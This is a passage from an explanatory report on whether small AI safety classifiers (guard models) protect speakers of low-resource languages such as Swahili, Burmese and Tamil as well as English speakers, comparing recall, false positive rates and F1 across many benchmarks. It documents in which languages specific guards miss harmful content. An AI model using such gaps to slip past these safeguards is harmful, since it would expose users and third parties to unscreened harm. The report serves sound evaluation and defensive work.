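# Whether small safety classifiers protect speakers of low-resource languages equally

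## What is a small safety classifier, and what would equal protection mean?

A safety classifier, or guard model, is software that reads the messages between a person and an AI chat system and labels each one safe or unsafe. Chatbot operators use guard models to catch requests for help with fraud, weapons or self-harm, and to catch harmful answers before anyone reads them. The guard model is separate from the chat model, the large language model that writes the answers, so an operator can retrain or replace one without changing the other.

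Developers have built most guards for English and a few other widely written languages, as Bansal and Mishra note in *CREST* (2025), a paper on a guard for 100 languages. People also write to chatbots in many other languages. If a guard catches nine harmful messages in ten in English but six in ten in Javanese, Javanese speakers get less protection from the same product, and they see no sign of this on the screen. The worry is greatest for small guards, which need little enough computing power to check every message or run on a phone, but have less capacity for many languages.

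### Where the guard sits and how it reaches a verdict

An operator can place a guard before the chat model, after it, or both. A guard placed before the model reads the user's message and can stop it from reaching the model. A guard placed after the model reads the answer, usually together with the message, because an answer such as "about two spoonfuls" means little without the question. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard from Meta that can do either job. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard that reads only the user's message, and acknowledges that the chat model can still give a harmful answer to a message the guard let through.

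The operator decides what happens to a flagged message, and its software may block the message, log it, or send it to a larger model or a human reviewer. A harmful message that the guard misses still goes to the chat model, which has its own training to refuse. The guard's miss rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of harmful messages that get through at that point, and the rate for the whole system may be lower.

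Guards come in two main designs. One uses an encoder, a language model that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning but doesn't write text itself. A classification head, a thin layer added on top of the encoder, turns those numbers into a probability that the text is unsafe. Bansal and Mishra built their guard this way. They added a single-layer head with two outputs to XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder trained on text in 100 languages. They then trained the whole model on an English safety dataset of 30,000 labelled examples and its translations into 12 other languages.

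The other design trains a language model, like the ones behind chatbots, to write the word "safe" or "unsafe". Such a model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. If the verdict is "unsafe", the Meta guard then writes the numbers of the rules that the message breaks. Fedorov and colleagues found that their guard needed only 20 of its base model's roughly 128,000 tokens for this output, so they removed the connections to all the others from its output layer.

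A generative guard can name the kind of harm it detects without extra components. Another reason to choose this design, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*, is that the guard can more directly reuse what its base model has learned. An encoder guard tends to be smaller. Both types get their knowledge of languages largely from the base model. Safety training then teaches them to distinguish harmful from harmless content, often with examples in far fewer languages than the base model was trained on.

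### Why operators want small models

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A typical full-size guard has 7 to 8 billion of them, and "small" here means up to about 1.5 billion. Each parameter takes up memory, and ordinary models use nearly all of them to process each token. At the usual precision of two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's guard takes up 14.9 gigabytes. The small Llama Guard 3-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters despite its name, takes up 2.8. Fedorov and colleagues reduced a version of it to 440 megabytes by storing most of the numbers less precisely and removing parts of the network. It ran on an ordinary Android phone and began outputting its classification within two and a half seconds. The encoders that Bansal and Mishra used have 279 million and 560 million parameters.

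A guard that checks both the message and the answer runs twice in every exchange while the user waits, so cost and delay add up quickly. Astroware's deployment plan therefore uses a guard with 0.8 billion parameters to check every request, and a version five times the size can recheck borderline cases. Bansal and Mishra also argue for running guards on phones and laptops and in cars, where a small model works offline and private messages need not leave the device.

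A small classifier may serve some users worse, because a model of fixed size has less capacity for each language as it covers more of them. Researchers call this capacity dilution.

### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for a model to learn from. The easiest definition to check uses a language's share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages and a main source of training text for large language models. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies a language as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%.

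Whether a language counts as low-resource does not depend on how many people speak it. Bengali falls in the lowest band even though it has 285 million native speakers, according to the figure Deng and colleagues cite. Swahili has over 100 million speakers, but the Center for Democracy & Technology, or CDT (2024), an American digital-rights group, still counts it as low-resource because it lacks good training data.

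Even the archive percentages are approximate. Common Crawl explains that they cover only HTML pages and count each page under its main language, which an automatic detector identifies. The detector can identify 160 languages, so any other language gets no share, however much of it is online. A page that mixes two languages counts only towards the one the detector ranks first.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify particular languages. Deng and colleagues put Swahili in the low band and Thai in the medium one. Bansal and Mishra list Swahili, Tamil and Filipino among their 13 *high-resource* training languages, and Thai among their 11 low-resource test languages. CDT (2025) studied moderation in Tamil because it regards Tamil as low-resource. An average over "low-resource languages" therefore covers different groups of speakers in these works, and a good result for "high-resource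 languages" might include Swahili.

The confusion over "low-resource" goes well beyond safety research. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found that label or a similar one attached to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to over a billion. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an earlier review of 150 papers, found that the term most often meant a lack of data, though papers differed over whether that meant labelled examples, raw text or test sets. Other papers used it to mean a language's political standing, a shortage of trained linguists or basic software, or how little say a community has over the technology others build for it.

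Sometimes a language is short of data partly because researchers classify its data under another language. Massoud and Ahmadi score languages from 0 to 100 on the resources available for them, and Malay scores only 24 despite having roughly 250 million speakers. Researchers classify most of the data from the Malay-speaking world as Indonesian, which ranks 11th of all languages. A language's level of resources can also change over time. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) uses the term "low-resourced" because it describes a state rather than a permanent trait, and gives Arabic as an example of a language that is no longer low-resourced.

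Data scarcity still helps predict how well models will cope with a language. In the *ABAQUS* data, which cover 112 languages for this test, the amount of translated text available in a language tracked models' reading-comprehension scores fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation with the number of speakers was much weaker, at 0.27. But for judging a guard, results for named languages are more useful than averages over a band of languages.

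### Recall, false positives and the trouble with F1

A guard can mistakenly pass a harmful message or flag a harmless one. Four measures describe how often it makes these mistakes.

- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the guard wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful.
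- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, that is, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a guard that does badly on either gets a poor F1.

Precision alone can make a safety classifier look much better than it is. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that a classifier named Laya had a precision of 72.3% and a recall of 6.1% on HateXplain, a collection of posts for testing hate-speech detectors. Nearly three-quarters of its flags were correct, but it missed about 94 of every 100 posts it should have caught.

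F1 would expose Laya, but it has its own weakness for comparing languages. In an invented example, a guard serves two languages and receives 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless messages in each.

| Invented example | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 900 | 700 |
| Harmful messages missed | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 450 | 180 |
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 2% |
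| Precision | 66.7% | 79.5% |
| F1 | 76.6% | 74.5% |

The guard misses three times as many harmful messages in language B, even though the F1 scores differ by only about two points, which most readers would consider nearly equal. The guard also flags fewer harmless messages in language B, which raises its precision and offsets most of the lost recall in the F1 formula.

F1 also depends on how common harmful messages are in the test, while recall and the false positive rate do not. Suppose the guard's recall and false positive rate in each language stayed the same. If half of all messages were harmful, F1 would be 92.3% in A and 81.4% in B. If only one in a hundred were harmful, F1 would be 26.3% in A and 38.0% in B, and the guard would appear to work better in B even though it misses three times the share of harmful messages there. Two tests of the same guard can therefore disagree about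 which language it serves worse merely because they contain different proportions of harmless messages.

### Missed harm and over-blocking are separate injuries

When a guard misses a harmful message, it may put the writer at risk, such as someone in distress who asks about self-harm and receives instructions, or a third party, such as the target of a scam that the chatbot helped write. When a guard blocks a harmless message, it harms only the writer, who may have asked about a medicine or a news report from a war. Blocking harmless messages does not undo the harm from missing harmful ones, because the two errors affect different people, or the same people at different times.

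Social media platforms had both problems well before chatbots did. *Lost in Translation* (Iyer, 2025) reports that CDT's research on Maghrebi Arabic and Swahili found that inaccurate moderation had made users lose trust in platforms and had suppressed speech. The consultancy BSR found both problems when it reviewed Meta's handling of content from Israel and Palestine in 2021 and 2022. According to a Human Rights Watch statement on the review (2022), Meta's systems had acted too often against Arabic posts compared with Hebrew ones, and too seldom against Hebrew posts that broke the rules. BSR attributed the lax treatment of Hebrew largely to the lack of a Hebrew classifier.

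The results for Astroware's small guard show why the two kinds of error should be reported separately. In a multilingual test, the guard wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless English messages and missed 0.3% of harmful ones. It wrongly flagged 68.5% and missed 5.8% for the languages of India and its neighbours, and wrongly flagged 62.7% and missed 8.7% for Southeast Asian languages. Judged by recall alone, the drop from 99.7% for English to 94.2% for the Indic group might seem mild, even though the guard wrongly flags about two in three harmless messages in those languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* itself treats over-refusal and missed harm as two rates that a multilingual guard must control separately.

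### What "equally" can mean

The strictest relevant definition in machine learning fairness research is "equalized odds", from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). A guard meets it if it flags the same share of harmful messages in every language (equal recall) and the same share of harmless messages in every language (equal false positive rates). *Fairness Metrics* (2020) pairs it with a looser standard, "equality of opportunity", which requires only equal recall.

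The looser standard was meant for decisions where a positive verdict benefits the person concerned, and *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) describes it as equality in the beneficial outcome only. With a loan application, that outcome is clear, but with a guard it depends on the person affected. The target of a scam benefits when the guard flags it, so recall should be equal. The false positive rate is the one to equalise for a nurse with a legitimate question about overdoses, who benefits from not being flagged.

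A well-known drawback of all these kinds of equality is that an operator can achieve them by making protection worse. In the invented example, raising the threshold for a flag in language A until recall fell to 70% would satisfy equal recall without making speakers of B any safer. A fourth standard avoids this by setting a minimum for every language, such as recall of at least 85% with a false positive rate of at most 5%. Language A would pass, and language B would fail on recall. However, a minimum still allows differences above it. A guard with 99% recall in English and 86% in Swahili would pass, although it misses 14 times as large a share of harmful content in Swahili.

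For a safety product, a minimum seems the more useful of the two standards, provided that the operator also publishes the protection gap, which is the difference between the guard's scores in English and in another language on comparable items. The minimum shows whether speakers of a language are adequately protected, and the gap shows whether they are protected as well as English speakers. Both should cover recall and the false positive rate, for the reasons given in the invented example.

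### How one threshold for all languages creates a gap

Most guards can produce a score between 0 and 1 for each message, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the software flags it. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. According to *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), operators of live services keep the false positive rate low to avoid annoying ordinary users, which requires a fairly high threshold. The same paper shows that moving the threshold has little effect on some guards. One that wrote out its reasoning before its verdict gave 99.8% of messages a score of almost exactly 0 or 1.

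Protection can become unequal when an operator picks the threshold on English messages and applies it to every other language. If messages in another language tend to get lower scores, more of both the harmful and the harmless ones fall below the threshold. The classifier then has lower recall and fewer false positives in that language, as in language B.

The threshold could explain about 12 of the 20 points of B's shortfall in recall, assuming that the scores of harmful and harmless messages each form a bell curve and that all the curves have the same width. Under that assumption, if the operator lowers the threshold for B until the guard flags 5% of harmless messages, the same rate as in A, recall in B rises from 70% to about 82%. The other 8 points remain because the guard is worse at separating harmful from harmless messages in B, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Raising recall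 to 90% would mean flagging nearly 10% of harmless messages. F1 is a poor guide to these choices because it falls to about 72.5% after the first adjustment and to about 65% after the second, so an operator who tuned the guard by F1 would leave B's threshold unchanged.

Real classifiers show such differences in score. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial classifiers and accepted an answer only if its probability reached 0.9. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, 59% of requests cleared the threshold in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Lower accuracy explains only part of the gap, because even among requests that a classifier got right in both English and the other language, the English version cleared the threshold more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average, depending on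 the classifier. These classifiers were sorting everyday requests, such as setting an alarm, and were not guards. But a guard that behaved the same way could correctly rate a harmful Swahili message as more likely unsafe than safe and still let it through because the score was below the threshold.

Separate thresholds did not remove the difference either. Yao and colleagues fitted one for each language, aiming at the same 5% error rate among accepted answers, but the share of requests that cleared the threshold was still 17 to 19 points higher in English. This is consistent with the invented example, where part of the gap arose because the guard was worse at interpreting the language.

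A score can also be too high for the model's accuracy. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that output probabilities for fixed options. The models had 26 to 57 billion parameters, far more than a small guard. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by only 1.8. The gap was wider on content-safety tasks, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues, because a model's confidence can be lower in Swahili than in English and still be too high for its accuracy in Swahili.

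For a guard, the more familiar form of the problem is giving a harmless message too high a score for harm. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective API, Google's tool for rating how toxic a comment is, rated German text as more toxic than text in other languages, so a site that removed everything above a fixed rating would have removed too much German text. German is about as well resourced as any language other than English. Astroware's guard errs in the same direction, over-blocking heavily in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. Its developers set a separate threshold for each category of harm, but not for each language.

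## Do guard models of any size do worse in low-resource languages?

Most guard models do worse in low-resource languages, including those with 7 billion parameters or more. The loss ranges from about one point of F1 to nearly all of a guard's usefulness, depending on the guard and the language. A few guards score about the same in every language, though some of these score badly in all of them.

### The gap in machine-translated tests

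*Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Roth and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic comparison of four guards, each built on a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used Google Translate to put three English safety tests into eight other languages, and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, as Deng and colleagues had done. Chinese, German and Russian formed the high-resource group, Arabic, Korean and Indonesian the medium one, and Bengali and Swahili the low one.

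They reported results by group for Aegis-Defensive, a version of Meta's Llama Guard with further training on a safety dataset called Aegis.

| F1 of Aegis-Defensive | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 84.95 | 82.63 | 77.92 | 66.69 |
| ToxicChat | 63.83 | 53.70 | 45.00 | 23.08 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.33 | 63.90 | 61.01 | 52.18 |

F1 falls at every step in all three tests. From English to the low-resource group, it drops by 17 or 18 points on two tests and by 41 on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot. This guard raises more false alarms in low-resource languages. False alarms lower F1 most in tests with few harmful items, which may explain part of the difference between the tests. Some of the loss could also come from bad translations, because Yang and colleagues used only Google Translate.

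The other guards also scored lower outside English. Across four guards and five tests, the English score was higher than the average for the other languages in 19 of 20 comparisons. The size of the drop varied widely. On Aegis, MD-Judge, built on the Mistral 7B model, fell from 84.62 in English to 35.30 in the other languages. Llama Guard 3, which Meta designed for several languages, scored lower in English but fell only from 68.82 to 63.66.

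### How over-flagging can pass for better protection

The one exception among the 20 comparisons was Aegis-Defensive on XSafety, where its F1 score was 67.61 in English and 73.12 in other languages. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its false positive rate, which was high in low-resource languages on the Aegis data. XSafety contains only unsafe items, so precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall, which means a guard that flagged every message would score 100.

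Based on the F1 scores, I calculate that the guard flagged about 51% of the English items and 58% of the others. If the test had also included harmless items, the extra flags would have lowered the guard's precision. A guard can therefore score higher on a test with only harmful items in a language it handles badly, so such a result is evidence of equal protection only if it is reported with a false positive rate.

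### Guards that are strong only in English

The objection about translation applies less to RTP-LX, another of the tests. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) explains that people adapted its prompts for each language instead of translating them literally. Native speakers then labelled the prompts for harms such as insults, identity attacks and microaggressions.

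The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares several guards on RTP-LX in English, nine other widely used languages and a group of 30 more. The report promotes its own guard, but its scores below for one rival, Llama Guard 3, are within a point of those Yang and colleagues had already measured, which were 49.4 in English and 45.3 in the other languages.

| F1 on RTP-LX prompts | English | Chinese | Arabic | 30 other languages |
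|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 77.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 | 73.4 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 42.7 |

Nvidia's NemoGuard has the best score of the seven guard models in English and the worst on the 30 other languages. An operator who chose a guard by its English score would pick the one that serves speakers of those other languages least well. Scores also drop in languages with more resources. In Arabic, a medium-resource language, WildGuard scores less than a fifth of what it does in English. PolyGuard, which its developers trained on 17 languages, loses much less but still falls by nearly 13 points.

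Llama Guard 3 shows the opposite pattern, with a gap of only four points but poor scores everywhere. Judged only by how equal its scores are, it would be the second-fairest guard in the table, after its successor, yet it protects English speakers worse than PolyGuard protects speakers of the 30 other languages.

Its low score may have more to do with its rules for what counts as harmful than with language. Each guard learns its own list of harms, and RTP-LX includes some, such as microaggressions, that another list might leave out. Yang and colleagues tested this by adding RTP-LX's rules to the guard's instructions. Llama Guard 3 improved from 49.4 to 60.2 in English but only from 45.3 to 50.2 in the other languages, so the gap grew from four points to ten. The original gap was small partly because the guard was applying the wrong rules in every language. Llama Guard 2, however, improved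 more in the other languages than in English, and the gap narrowed in four of the experiment's eight comparisons and widened in the other four.

### Ten African languages

The tests so far contain few African languages, and most were first written in English. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from questions that African experts wrote. The questions came from a Google project in which 155 people from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers, wrote 8,091 queries on sensitive subjects. One is about whether Nigeria should run a campaign to counter young smokers' belief that their age protects them from the health risks.

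Abdullahi and colleagues took a subset of the English queries and turned each into a test for guards:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how an AI assistant should respond to such a query in that country.
2. Two other large models wrote conversations of three to five turns. For each query, the assistant kept to all the rules in one conversation and broke at least one rule in the other.
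3. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages, and the researchers discarded pairs that scored poorly on an automatic quality check.

The remaining test set has 2,307 conversations in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu, and 2,449 in English. The guard has to decide whether the assistant in each conversation broke the rules.

The researchers ran 15 models in three settings: rules and conversation both in English, rules in English with the conversation in an African language, and both in the African language. Eight of the models were guards, and seven were general-purpose language models. Five of the guards have fixed rules from their training, while the other three (DynaGuard and the two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard) can apply whatever rules the operator supplies.

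| F1 on UbuntuGuard | All English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Guards with fixed rules** | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| **Guards that read the operator's rules** | | | |
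| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 |
| **General-purpose models** | | | |
| DeepSeek 671B | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 94.24 | 80.25 | 64.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.56 | 80.87 | 73.31 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 98.48 | 81.36 | 75.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.17 | 77.32 | 69.68 |
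| Qwen 8B | 98.04 | 68.72 | 71.75 |

Fourteen of the 15 models scored highest in English. NemoGuard's score fell most sharply, to an F1 of 1.41. About half the conversations in the test break the rules, so this score means NemoGuard caught fewer than one violation in a hundred.

PolyGuard is the exception, with scores that are nearly flat but low. Each query produced one conversation that kept the rules and one that broke them. If the final test kept roughly that balance, flagging every conversation would give a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67. PolyGuard scored below that F1 in all three settings, and CultureGuard only just reached it when everything was in an African language.

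The low English scores of some guards are weak evidence of trouble with the language. Llama Guard 3 scored 50 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B, the model it is built on, scored 96. The likely reason is that Llama Guard judges conversations by its own fixed rules, while the general-purpose model uses the rules written for the test. For guards with fixed rules, the change in score from one column to the next is therefore more informative than the score itself.

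The middle setting is probably the closest to ordinary use, since a company can write its rules once in English and apply them to everyone. Even there, the best guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, loses 12 points. Translating the rules into the language of the conversation lowered scores for 11 of the 15 models but raised DynaGuard's by nearly eight points, so an operator would need to test both versions of the rules on its own guard.

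Error rates varied widely among the ten languages. When the rules were in English, the models that Abdullahi and colleagues studied in most detail misjudged 19% of Swahili conversations and 41% of Ewe ones. When the rules were in the same language as the conversation, the error rate was 24% for Swahili, 32% for Zulu, 42% for Luganda and 44% for Nyanja. Random guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. The Nyanja figure is based on only 39 conversations and the Luganda figure on 74, so their order could easily change in a larger test. The figures for Swahili and Ewe are based on 435 and 345 conversations.

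### Does scale act as a buffer?

Abdullahi and colleagues argue that size acts as a "multilingual safety buffer" because a larger model has learned more from its training text about how languages correspond, so its performance drops less outside English. Some of their results fit this argument. When everything was in an African language, DeepSeek, by far the largest model, came first, and Llama 70B beat Llama 8B by seven points, although the two Llama models also come from different releases. Qwen 32B beat Qwen 8B by less than two points in that setting, but by 12 when the rules were in English.

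The results for the two sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard contradict the claim. With everything in an African language, the 120-billion-parameter version scored 51.96 and the 20-billion version scored 78.27. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training tied the larger model too closely to English patterns of harm. This may be part of the reason, because the 120B guard scored 13 points below the general-purpose model it came from, while the 20B guard scored three points above its own. But the smaller general-purpose model also outscored the larger one, 75.36 to 64.61, so safety training for guard work cannot explain the whole gap between the two guards.

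The larger guard trailed the smaller one by only three points when the rules were in English and the conversation was in an African language. The gap grew to 26 points when the rules were in the African language too. The larger model could evidently follow the conversations nearly as well as the smaller one, and most of its trouble came from applying translated rules. An operator who kept the rules in English would hardly notice that the larger model did worse.

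Other tests of guards in two sizes also give mixed results. On RTP-LX, ShieldGemma 27B and 9B are level in English, but the larger one is nearly seven points better on the 30 other languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *AfriGuard* that the 9B version did better than the 27B one on a newer African test. Larger guards seem to do better in many cases, but model family and training can matter more than size. These results don't settle how small guards perform, since the smallest model in the UbuntuGuard comparison has 7 billion parameters.

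### Missed harm and over-blocking in full-size guards

Azime and colleagues measured missed harm and false alarms separately in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The chat model Grok 3 wrote prompts in English about situations in the countries where these languages are spoken, half meant to be safe and half unsafe. Three native speakers per language labelled the prompts, and annotators reviewed the machine translations. The test has about 1,000 prompts in each language.

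Nearly half of the guards had a weighted F1 of 53.1 or less in the African languages. Weighted F1 averages the F1 for recognising unsafe prompts and the F1 for recognising safe ones. Tossing a coin would score about 50 on a test with equal numbers of each, so these guards gave operators almost no information about whether a prompt was harmful.

Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harmful content, while the other guards tended to flag safe prompts. Speakers of the same language can therefore face opposite problems depending on which guard a company uses. Azime and colleagues also found that models that were better at recognising unsafe intent often had larger gaps between English and African languages, as NemoGuard and WildGuard did on RTP-LX.

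Current AI can handle these languages. General-purpose chat models, both open and closed, did better than the specialised guards at the same task. An open 9-billion-parameter model with extra training on African languages averaged 90.6, and its 4-billion-parameter version did slightly better in the African languages than in English.

UbuntuGuard contains a less obvious case of over-blocking. CultureGuard, which Nvidia researchers trained for several languages but no African ones, missed a larger share of violations in English than when everything was in an African language. Yet its F1 was about 20 points lower in the African-language setting. Because it missed fewer violations there, the lower F1 must come from many more false alarms, so CultureGuard's main failure in these languages is flagging conversations that followed the rules.

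The clearest figures on over-blocking come from Southeast Asia. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) reports the F1 and false positive rate of rival guards in English and seven other languages. The table shows F1 scores for four of the guards in four of the languages, on users' messages about general safety topics, with false positive rates in brackets.

| F1 (false positive rate, %) | English | Thai | Tamil | Burmese |
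|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 84.1 (12.0) | 79.5 (11.6) | 78.2 (11.2) | 69.2 (10.8) |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 79.4 (9.2) | 75.5 (11.2) | 73.1 (45.4) | 67.8 (36.3) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.6 (13.5) | 62.2 (9.2) | 54.9 (10.0) | 32.6 (8.4) |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 8B | 85.6 (33.9) | 83.6 (35.9) | 72.2 (32.3) | 72.1 (51.0) |

Llama Guard 4 wrongly flags 9% of harmless messages in English and 45% in Tamil, yet its F1 is only about six points lower in Tamil, probably because it also flags more of the harmful messages. For Tamil speakers, this means that nearly half of their ordinary questions on sensitive subjects would be flagged. Llama Guard 3 is older and smaller but much better for them, since its false positive rate barely changes between languages. Over-flagging could also explain why Llama Guard 4 scored higher outside English on RTP-LX, although the Qwen report gives no false positive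 rates for that result.

ShieldGemma 9B has the opposite problem. In Burmese, its F1 is less than half its English figure even though it raises fewer false alarms, so the loss must come from missed harmful messages. Much of that loss seems to come from a threshold that is too high for Burmese. Tasawong and colleagues also measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how well a guard's scores separate harmful from harmless messages across all thresholds. ShieldGemma's area fell from 86.0 in English to 75.4 in Burmese, a much smaller drop than in F1, so a lower threshold would recover part of the missing protection. Llama Guard 4's area fell from 92.6 in English to 76.2 in Tamil, so a higher threshold would stop some of its false alarms but would not make it work as well as it does in English.

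Sometimes the script alone seems to cause the false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a failure in which any text in a non-Latin script received a higher harm score, so that the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" was rated almost certainly unsafe. Astroware's developers attribute this to training data with an uneven balance of harmful and harmless examples across languages. Script cannot fully explain Llama Guard 4's false alarms, however, because its false positive rate in Thai, which also has a non-Latin script, is close to its rate in English.

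### Messages and answers

Most of these results concern users' messages. A guard that classifies the chat model's answers has more text to use, which might make up for weaker performance in the language. The Qwen report gives some support for this. On PolyGuard-Response, a test of answers, WildGuard's F1 falls from 74.5 in English to 44.4 in Arabic, while on RTP-LX prompts it falls from 93.9 to 17.3. NemoGuard's F1 is 13 points lower in Arabic than in English on the answers and 74 points lower on the prompts. The two tests contain different material, though, so the smaller gap may have nothing to do with classifying answers.

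In the Southeast Asian results, however, Llama Guard 3 loses more between English and Burmese on answers than on messages. Its F1 drops 23 points on answers, from 79.5 to 56.6, and 15 points on messages. ShieldGemma 9B loses less on answers than on messages. An operator cannot assume that checking the answer will catch what the check on the message missed in the same language.

### Where the gap nearly closes

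Some guards score fairly well and almost equally across languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained specifically for English and ten Indic languages. Its average F1 on users' messages was 0.891 in English and 0.879 in the other ten, a gap of about one point on the 100-point scale used above. The gap on answers was also about one point. The largest version of the guard that Tasawong and colleagues trained for Southeast Asia scored 88.1 in English and 82.3 in Burmese, a smaller drop than for any of the four guards in the table above.

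Those results show that a guard doesn't have to do much worse in these languages, but training on a language does not guarantee a good result. Astroware's training data included eight Indic and six Southeast Asian languages, with many harmless examples in each. Its 4-billion-parameter guard, about half the size of a typical full-size guard, still wrongly flagged 60.7% of harmless messages in the Indic languages and 52.6% in the Southeast Asian languages, though it missed few harmful ones.

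## Does a smaller classifier widen the gap?

A smaller classifier usually widens the gap. When a developer releases a guard in two sizes, the small version often scores nearly as well as the full-size one in English but much worse in many other languages. On RTP-LX messages, the gap roughly doubles from the full-size to the small version in three guard families. In Burmese, two small guards catch hardly any harmful messages. The effect is weaker for the chat model's answers and for widely written languages, and good multilingual training can matter more than size.

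### Why only matched families can answer the question

Comparing guards from different developers is a poor way to measure the effect of size. ShieldGemma 27B scores 20 points below PolyGuard 7B on the 30 less-covered languages of RTP-LX, but the two guards also have different base models, training data and lists of harms.

A proper experiment would train the same guard at two sizes on the same examples. The closest substitute is a matched family, a set of guards from one developer that differ mainly in size and share most of their training data. English scores serve as the control. If the small guard is worse at judging harm in general, its score should be lower than the large guard's by a similar amount in every language. A larger gap outside English would mean that the smaller size further disadvantages speakers of other languages.

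The choice of base model can still confound a comparison of classifier sizes. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) used the same data to train guards from two base models of similar size. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests that Deng and colleagues compiled in ten languages, the gap was 7.5 points for the guard based on Qwen2.5 7B and 12.6 for the one based on Ministral 8B. The gap can therefore differ by about five points between guards of almost the same size.

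Four of the five families in the table below appeared earlier. The fifth, YuFeng-XGuard, comes from a paper of the same name by Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba. The table shows rounded F1 scores, but the gaps are calculated from the unrounded ones.

| Family, test and languages compared with English | Size | English | Other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, RTP-LX, all others | 7B | 91.3 | 83.2 | 8.1 |
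| | 0.5B | 92.3 | 71.6 | 20.7 |
| PolyGuard, MultiJail, all others | 7B | 93.9 | 86.4 | 7.5 |
| | 0.5B | 94.4 | 73.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, RTP-LX, 30 less-covered | 8B | 92.1 | 83.9 | 8.2 |
| | 4B | 91.6 | 79.8 | 11.8 |
| | 0.6B | 90.2 | 72.2 | 18.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, RTP-LX, less-covered | 8B | 87.7 | 79.8 | 7.9 |
| | 0.6B | 87.7 | 73.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, Meta's internal test, eight others | 8B | 93.9 | 88.8 | 5.1 |
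| | 1B | 89.9 | 85.4 | 4.5 |
| | 1B, compressed | 90.4 | 84.5 | 6.0 |
| CREST, six translated tests, eleven low-resource | 560M | 86.3 | 84.8 | 1.6 |
| | 279M | 83.7 | 81.5 | 2.2 |

### PolyGuard: better in English, worse elsewhere

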